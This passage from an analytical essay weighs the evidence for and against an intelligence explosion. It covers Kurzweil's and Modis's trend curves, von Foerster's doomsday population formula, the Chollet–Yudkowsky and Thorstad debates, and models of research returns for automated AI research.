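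Better lists would not help if everyone who compiles one has the same bias. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) plays devil's advocate and suggests that history may only appear to accelerate because people remember recent events and forget most old ones. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would know of either in a thousand years.

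The dates in his merged list of 28 milestones fit that suspicion. From the invention of agriculture onwards, each gap between milestones takes up roughly 40% to 60% of the time then remaining before 2000, except the last, which takes up 90%. Events spaced this way cluster near whatever year the compiler counts back from. A scholar in 1900 with the same habits of memory could have drawn a similar line ending in 1900. But real acceleration towards a singularity near 2000 would produce the same spacing, so the old dates cannot show which explanation is right.

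Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones, and later events can test the two forecasts. The exponential predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. The S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and the one after in 2078. Twenty years after his original forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the first three milestones predicted by the exponential had not appeared. He again decided what counted as a milestone, and someone who included smartphones, gene editing and chatbots could fill a few of the gaps, but nobody could find a milestone for every six days of 2022.

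This objection does not hold for the computing data. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves, Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether any calculator from 1901 could compete on price and performance with one from 2001. That is a good answer for computers, since their speed and price can be measured without deciding which inventions matter.

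### Where an exponential curve bends

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential has no such point, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it seems to lie flat for six or seven years and then shoot up on a graph that stops at 1,000. On a graph that stops at a million, the same curve seems to bend ten years later. Modis made the same point with four graphs of one exponential, on which the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7.

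Kurzweil's own parable suggests that a knee makes more sense as the moment when a growing quantity becomes large compared with something else. Lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it after seven more doublings. The timing matters to the owner only because the lake has a fixed size. For computing, Kurzweil's comparison is with the human brain.

Modis also argued that every exponential is the start of an S-curve, and that by the time growth seriously affects society, it has usually reached about a tenth of its final level. That would leave room for roughly a tenfold increase, far too little for a Singularity. Kurzweil's chain of technologies was meant to escape this limit, but Modis replied that such chains form larger S-curves, which also flatten.

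Later data contradicted two of Modis's examples. One was American oil, but annual crude production passed its 1970 peak in 2018 because drillers had learned to fracture shale, which is the kind of new link Kurzweil describes. Modis also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop growing for some time at about a third of the population, but it went well past half. His method is fragile because the ceiling it predicts depends on the period chosen. His S-curve for population levels off at about 9 billion people when fitted to the twentieth century, but at 1.75 trillion when fitted to the past 2,000 years. Modis therefore could not show that computing was close to its ceiling.

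### Computing power and intelligence

Even a perfect forecast of computing per dollar would not predict machine intelligence. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come from copying the brain's design. He thought that by about 2030 tiny robots in the capillaries would scan every connection in the brain. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked this part of the case in an exchange with Kurzweil in 2011.

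Kurzweil also responded to doubts about his estimate of the brain's capacity. If computing power doubles every year, he argued, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1,000 delays the date by only ten years. This protects the forecast against errors in the amount of computing needed, but not against the possibility that researchers lack the right program, which faster chips would not fix.

Developers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training them on vast quantities of text and other data. Scans of the brain contributed little to their design, contrary to what Kurzweil expected. But training takes enormous computing power, so he was right that cheap hardware would be one of the main causes of progress.

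### Friday, 13 November 2026

A forecast about population gives a cleaner test, because people are easier to count than milestones. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people in year t, and it becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The formula's root mean square deviation from the estimates was about 7%. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a single day was a joke. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and notes that the day was von Foerster's birthday.

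The reasoning behind it was serious. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people, who can communicate, join forces against nature instead, so that a larger population finds better ways to support itself. They therefore let growth per person rise almost in proportion to the number of people:

dN/dt ≈ a₀N²

This is the earlier growth equation with k = 2. Each doubling takes about half the time left until doomsday, which makes the generation ratio 0.5, as in Yudkowsky's series. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its general equation yields 0.50.) According to the paper, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the same equation and the data of his day.

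| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

Five weeks before the predicted doomsday, the formula's population figure is about 200 times too high, but the formula looked excellent for decades. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway between its publication and doomsday.

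By then population growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century. It peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, when the formula gave about 1.7%, so the population got ahead of the formula's total, and that lead hid the later slowdown. The actual rate then fell below 1%, while the formula's rate rose to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The break was visible in the growth rate long before it showed in the total.

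Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they preferred to having more children. China's birth limits applied to only about a fifth of humanity. Biological limits would eventually have stopped population from following the curve. By the end of 2022, the formula gives growth of 25% a year, roughly the rate if every woman of childbearing age had a baby each year and nobody died.

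*1960*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), describes a loop in which population growth drove technology and technology allowed more population growth, until people stopped turning greater wealth into larger families. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers, which is the step Solomonoff wrote into his equations. If so, the historical curve cannot replace the machine-design argument. The curve stopped accelerating when the supply of minds stopped keeping up, and the only reason to expect acceleration to resume is the claim that machines can supply more minds.

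### Steps, or a curve with shocks

Population stopped following the hyperbola, but an economy can grow without more people, so later writers looked at output. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides history into periods of steady exponential growth. In his account, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and roughly every 15 years under industry. The change to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the change to industry made it about 60 times faster again. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

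Hanson would expect a long period of steady growth between two jumps, and nothing in his account becomes infinite. The slowdown since the 1960s is therefore only weak evidence against him. It is also hard to say what would be strong evidence, because the pattern rests on two jumps and does not identify what will cause the next.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, keeps the single accelerating curve but allows for chance. It fits world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with a model in which random shocks can speed up or slow growth for long periods. The model gives a range of possible futures instead of one date. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model left something out. When he added natural resources that an economy can exhaust, the model could end in collapse.

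That date is very close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement is weak support. Estimates of ancient output derive largely from estimates of population, so Roodman's early data overlap with von Foerster's. World output has also grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s, whereas an accelerating curve should have steepened. Roodman's shocks can accommodate this fifty-year slowdown but cannot explain it.

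### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil has published enough dated forecasts for others to grade his record. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers from LessWrong to grade his predictions for the same year, and they judged about 42% true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

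Several forecasts from the 2001 essay and the 2005 book have since come due.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches his estimate of the brain's computing power | 2010 | About three years late |
| Drugs let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight | 2010–2015 | Wrong; the successful weight-loss drugs of the 2020s work largely by reducing appetite |
| Computers read on their own and model what they have read | 2010s | Roughly right, if the language models of about 2020 count |
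| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 50 to 400 |
| Scientists understand in detail how every brain region works | About 2025 | Wrong |

The fourth row gives a range because the result depends on how precise the calculations must be. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,600, does about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision and about eight times as many at low precision. Measured from the value of Kurzweil's curve for 2000, computing per dollar therefore doubled every 15 to 19 months. That is rapid exponential growth, but the doubling time did not shrink to 11 months, as his formula implies it should have. The new kind of hardware he expected, probably carbon nanotubes, has not replaced silicon either.

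His errors were mostly in predicting changes too early. He was most accurate on trends in electronics, though usually early even there, and least accurate where progress depended on understanding the body or the brain. His prediction of human-level AI by 2029 depends on software. He expected advances in software to come from brain science, but they came from elsewhere, so neither his successes in hardware nor his failures in biology are a good guide to whether he will be right.

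## The case that growth will slow

Sceptics of the Singularity hypothesis differ in how much they deny. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Thorstad considers one improbable, because nobody has produced good enough evidence for the growth it requires. Other sceptics object only to the timetable. Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, that they "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur", but expected it to take a very long time to arrive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent machines may exist in a century, but thinks enthusiasts overrate the chance.

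According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, and rejects only the idea of a sharp break in history. He thinks a single quantity, based on the flow of energy through a system, traces the development of galaxies, living things and aeroplanes, so superintelligence would be one more step in a long evolution.

A sceptic who rejects the intelligence explosion itself, and not only its date, has to show either that improvements run out or that their difficulty grows faster than the number of improvers.

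### Ideas get harder to find

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades because companies kept adding researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to an earlier version of the paper cited in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

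Thorstad cites similar figures from other fields. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and a more skilful angler still faces the same pond. Thorstad therefore doubts that replacing human researchers with machines would solve the problem. He concedes that human researchers spend ever longer learning what others have already discovered, and that machines would be much better at holding large stocks of knowledge.

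The usual reply is that automation supplies more researchers, and the chip industry's record suggests how many would be needed. From 1971 to 2014 the industry went through 21 or 22 doublings, and the work needed for each rose 18-fold over the period, or about 14% per doubling. The work factor d in the generation ratio, d/g, is therefore 1.14. If AI systems did all the designing, and twice the computing power ran twice as many of them, the productivity factor g would be 2 and the ratio 0.57, so each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. For doublings to keep a constant pace, each would only have to raise the designers' output by about 14%.

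This calculation's assumptions favor an explosion. It leaves out factories and assumes the difficulty of the work will not start rising faster. The figure for AI software could also be quite different, and AI researchers might run short of chips for their experiments.

It also isn't clear that doubling the computing power would double the research. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought assume that it roughly would in *Rebooting the singularity*, their reply to recent philosophical critics. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copies of a talented engineer called Ava. One reader objected that copies of one AI system would share the same training and blind spots, and that a company staffed by duplicates of a single engineer would be "a literal groupthink factory". Ava's copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and develop new ideas,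 while a company that hired ordinary engineers would have to accept weaker candidates as good ones became scarce. The reader granted that the first few copies would each add a full share, but expected later copies to add less. How much they would add depends on how differently the copies come to think, which the thought experiment can't establish.

Minds might also be much harder to improve than chips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among the objections of the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who suggests that computational complexity could hold back self-improvement. Suppose that reaching intelligence level N takes N² units of work in total, and that a machine at level N does N units a year. Going from level 10 to 11 takes 21 units of work, or about two years. Going from level 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which is also about two years. Intelligence rises only linearly, even though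 every machine designs a better one. But if the number of machines also rises in proportion to N, growth becomes exponential, so the dispute about Ava's copies matters even if the difficulty rises steeply.

Walsh also asks why human-level intelligence should be a critical threshold, since nothing in nature makes it special. It matters because people do AI research. A machine as good as they are can replace them, rather than just help them as a slightly worse one does, and its owners can run as many copies as they have chips for.

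### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Allen and Greaves argued that knowledge of a natural system gets harder to extend the deeper scientists go, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake and thought it would slow brain science in particular. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

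AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was playing on, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's main scientific answer was that the brain's design must be far simpler than its wiring. He argued that the human genome, after compression, holds about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. This is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. The argument limits how long the instructions for growing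 a brain can be, but it doesn't show that scientists can easily work out how the grown brain thinks, because a short program can behave in ways that are very hard to explain.

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) gave a different answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that engineers can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. He was right that they did not have to wait for understanding, but instead of scanning, developers took the third route and trained neural networks on data. Those networks now write programs and answer questions on most academic subjects, though even their developers can explain only a little of what happens inside them.

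Allen and Greaves were right about brain science, which is still far from a detailed account of human thought, but they underestimated how much AI could achieve without one. Their forecast for 2045 could still come true. The complexity brake might also slow AI if further progress requires developers to understand the systems they have trained.

### Minds and their surroundings

In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet rejected the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without regard to its surroundings. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and wrote that children who grow up without human company never acquire language. He argued that most human ability lies in books, tools and other people, so he expected a machine with a superhuman brain and a human body to achieve no more than a clever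 person does now. If brains alone gave people power, he reasoned, those with exceptionally high IQs would already be taking over the world.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that human brains differ very little. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average, so we can infer little from the achievements of clever people about a machine with those advantages. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees could conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

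Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Starting from only the rules, it surpassed in three days what human masters had learned over many generations. So a machine can sometimes do without inherited culture. But Go is unusually easy to learn this way, because a computer can simulate the whole game and determine the winner at once. A machine that studied medicine would have to wait for patients to recover, and one that studied chip production would have to wait for a factory to make the chips. Chollet's point still holds wherever learning depends on slow experiments.

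He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance on average over all possible problems. These include problems from worlds without any regularity, where nothing learned today would help tomorrow. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at

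(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. The rule does no better than guessing if the coin is fair, but it learns the bias of any coin that has one. A person can also spot a repeating sequence of one head and two tails, which the rule would miss. In a world with patterns, some minds can therefore be more general than others, and the theorem sets no limit at the human level.

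Chollet made a stronger argument when he observed that self-improving systems already exist. Better robots help to make better robots, and an empire can use its conquests to conquer more. He argued that such systems do not explode, because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck. Science also builds on itself, but he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, he accepted that a system can improve its own problem-solving and denied only that this typically ends in an explosion.

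Chollet claimed that self-improving systems grow in a straight line or an S-curve. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy is such a system and has grown exponentially. A nuclear bomb is a feedback loop too, so the existence of slow loops doesn't guarantee that the next will be slow. Yet Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress in science had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies but gave no measurements to support that explanation. The chip industry's record suggests another explanation, that the problems had become harder.

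Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about whether faster thinking would speed up AI research. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, and suggested that progress might speed up 50-fold. If Chollet was right, it would hardly speed up. Neither man had data, though researchers can at least measure how much AI tools speed up AI work.

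Yudkowsky also doubted that a civilisation must outperform any single mind. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online. Yudkowsky inferred that human brains combine poorly, because speech carries so little information between them. The game also gives reason to doubt that a thousand copies of an AI researcher would do a thousand times the work, unless the copies coordinate much better than people do.

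Chollet's 2017 essay is out of date in describing AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as Go or sorting images into categories. Modern systems are much more general. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Early language models did badly on it, but later systems solved most of the puzzles in its first version. His argument about bottlenecks, which remains the better part of the essay, does not depend on AI systems being narrow.

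### The burden of proof

In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad grants more than Chollet does. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that would have to follow. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. An explosion within months would therefore require even faster growth, sustained through many doublings.

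He regards this as an extraordinary claim, one that is improbable before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. Besides the difficulty of finding ideas, he cites bottlenecks and physical limits, either of which could stop the growth. The burden of proof depends on the comparison. Few technologies have grown so fast for so long, but no earlier technology could do people's research for them.

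Thorstad next argues that the hypothesis's leading defenders have not met the burden. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

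His longest criticism concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of an explosion as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, might stay low. For example, developers could train a system on a whole library or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason why they should add up to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight into software might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this merely restates the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

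Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth relied on Moore's law. He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort. Each doubling adds more units of capacity than the last, so the effort needed per unit must fall in inverse proportion to the capacity already reached. Once the system adds its own effort, in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes hyperbolic, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and becoming infinite after 18.

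Thorstad answers that the effort per doubling in Moore's law rose 18-fold rather than staying constant. This correction changes the model less than he suggests. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose a few million-fold, so the effort per additional transistor fell steeply. In the growth equation dI/dt = cI^k, the correction lowers k from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives infinite growth at a finite date.

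Thorstad's other, more damaging correction is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

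Part of that pattern comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. The evaluation group METR has since proposed the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, which has grown at least exponentially. But a system that can complete a task twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent, or twice as good at designing its successor.

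The published replies concede some points. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the hypothesis has better support than the strong one and is nearly as worrying, though they also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning. Thorstad excluded weaker economic claims from his attack and said they deserved serious consideration. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title *Against the singularity hypothesis* suggests, and much of it concerns how far and how long rapid growth would continue.

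### How high the ceiling is

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later founded a company that studies the brain, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that self-improving machines would run into a limit. He wrote that a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but people would only reach the same end point a little sooner. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook on AI that technologies have tended to follow S-curves, in which growth speeds up and then levels off, and have not grown without limit.

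A ceiling supports the sceptics only if it is low. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows an S-curve with a ceiling of a million. When it reaches 10,000, it is still growing at 99% of its original percentage rate. If 1 stands for human ability, an explosion could go far beyond it before the curve flattens. Hawkins also concedes part of what is in dispute when he says "a little sooner", since reaching the ceiling in two years instead of two hundred would be an explosion by most people's standards. Russell evidently saw no contradiction, because Thorstad lists his later work among the defences of the singularity hypothesis.

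Most proponents' arguments do not depend on anything becoming infinite. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explained that he meant "singularity" to suggest a black hole's event horizon, where nothing is infinite. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), reserves "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. An upper bound on intelligence rules out Hutter's singularity, but it rules out his explosion only if the bound is close to the human level.

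Diminishing returns do not necessarily create a ceiling. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit although every step is smaller than the last. But this example gives little support to the idea of an explosion. The sum needs more than 12,000 steps to pass 10, so at one step a year progress would be imperceptible.

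*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a quantity that grows in steps becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the times between improvements add up to a finite total and the improvements themselves add up without limit. In one example that meets both conditions, the nth improvement adds only 1/n, and the wait for it shrinks as 1/n^1.01. If the first step takes a year, the quantity becomes infinite after about a century. Yet it gains about 10 units in the first ten years and 69 in the first fifty, so the rise would look fairly steady for decades. A proof that a formula has a singularity therefore does not show that anything dramatic will happen soon.

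Practical limits may slow growth well before it reaches any theoretical ceiling. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. Most of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it was already over. AI developers have partly got round the problem by using many more chips, but this takes money, electricity and factories. People can raise these limits, but only as fast as they can build the factories and power supplies.

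## Whether research returns are high enough for an explosion

A developer who finds a more efficient way to train a model can use it on the chips she already has, without waiting for a new factory. Once trained, the model can help with the next improvement straight away. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI progress could run away even if the stock of chips never grew. They count as software everything in an AI system apart from the chips, including its training method, its data and the tools that let it act on its own. Slow factories could not stop what they call a "software intelligence explosion", but it would die out if new ideas became hard enough to find.

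### From returns to doubling times

Researchers express the difficulty of finding ideas as the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, a company that doubles all the research it has ever done gets four times as much out of the same chips. With S for software efficiency and R for cumulative effort, both set to 1 at the start,

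S = R^r

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI systems do all of it. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so new effort arrives in proportion to S:

dR/dt = cS = cR^r

Here c is a constant. This is the growth equation from the machine-design argument, with R in place of I and r in place of k, so growth is hyperbolic only if r is above 1.

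The generation ratio gives the pace. To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes d = 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. It also doubles the number of researchers, so g is 2 and

q = d/g = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(−(1 − 1/r))

In the table, the first doubling takes six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Research per doubling, compared with the one before | q | The tenth doubling takes | Time limit for all doublings |
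|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 | 2.4 years | none |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 6 months | none |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 4.6 years |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 | 10 days | 21 months |

With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. With r at 1.2, all the doublings together take about nine times as long as the first, and with r at 1.9, about 3.6 times as long. In the chip industry, each doubling has taken 14% more work than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5. But Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as on researchers, so that figure is too high for a loop that adds only researchers.

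The dividing line at r = 1 matters less if software can't improve very far. Suppose the best possible software is a thousand times as efficient as today's, or about ten doublings away. At a steady six months per doubling, researchers would get there in five years. With r at 1.2, they would need a little over three years, which is hardly an explosion. With r at 1.9, they would need 21 months. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treat the distance to the limits of software as a separate unknown. Their model also needs values for the initial speed-up from automation and the losses when many researchers work in parallel.

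The simple model assumes that AI systems do all the research, that r stays constant and that chips for experiments never run short. It also assumes that the AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion". The paper treats this result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

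### Where the estimates come from

No company has yet run its research without people, so every estimate of r comes from years in which people did the work. The method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency doubled every six months while effort doubled every nine months, r would be 1.5.

Eth and Davidson measured software progress by how much less computing power later systems needed for the same result. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it doubled about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. They settled on a doubling time of six months, between a figure they thought too slow and one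 they thought too fast. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which puts r above 1. AI software may have improved unusually fast, since in a study they cite of algorithms of every kind, close to half the classes had hardly become more efficient over several decades.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a 2024 paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found returns above 1 possible, on imperfect evidence that varied from field to field. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest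 for language models.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use a design feature called residual connections that owes much to work on computer vision, and a count of papers on language misses that work. So they also estimated research input from OpenAI's spending and staff. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its spending on computing power, or compute, grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input, the whole input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, and r is about 0.96. That is just below the threshold of 1, whereas the estimate based on papers is above it.

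Neither result is reliable enough to rule out the other. The OpenAI figures exclude university research, which probably grew more slowly and would raise r if included. They also depend on the assumption that software improved at a constant rate.

### The paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought these estimates to a much wider audience. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks; Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's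 work.

A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers, and once AI systems can do expert work, its chips could run far more copies of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million if each researcher needs up to ten times more or fewer tokens.

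That calculation assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models, leaving none for customers, and that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. But even if the lowest figure is a hundred times too high, there would still be 20,000 automated researchers, enough to greatly enlarge the workforce.

It is less clear whether a larger workforce would make progress much faster. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse, suggesting that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their present researchers. That is plausible, but each researcher would have more chips to use in a smaller workforce and fewer in a larger one.

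The authors then calculate how fast the loop could run. They use a more general model, in which λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find:

dS/dt = c·S^(1−β)·S^λ

In this model r is λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the last. (The simpler formula for q is the case in which λ is 1.) Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and their averages for the two components are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

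4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software would be about 500 times as efficient as at the start, and progress would be more than ten times as fast. If efficiency instead kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would improve only about 14-fold in the same 17 months.

The result depends heavily on two inputs. With λ at 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months. The length of the first doubling is also in dispute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, which means efficiency doubled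 every nine months. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of nine months, the tenfold acceleration takes nearly four years.

The calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump from thousands of researchers to millions. But the model isn't reliable for a jump that large. Even with λ at 1, a thousand times as many researchers would finish a 4.5-month doubling in just over three hours. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models only where inputs grow by a few per cent a year.

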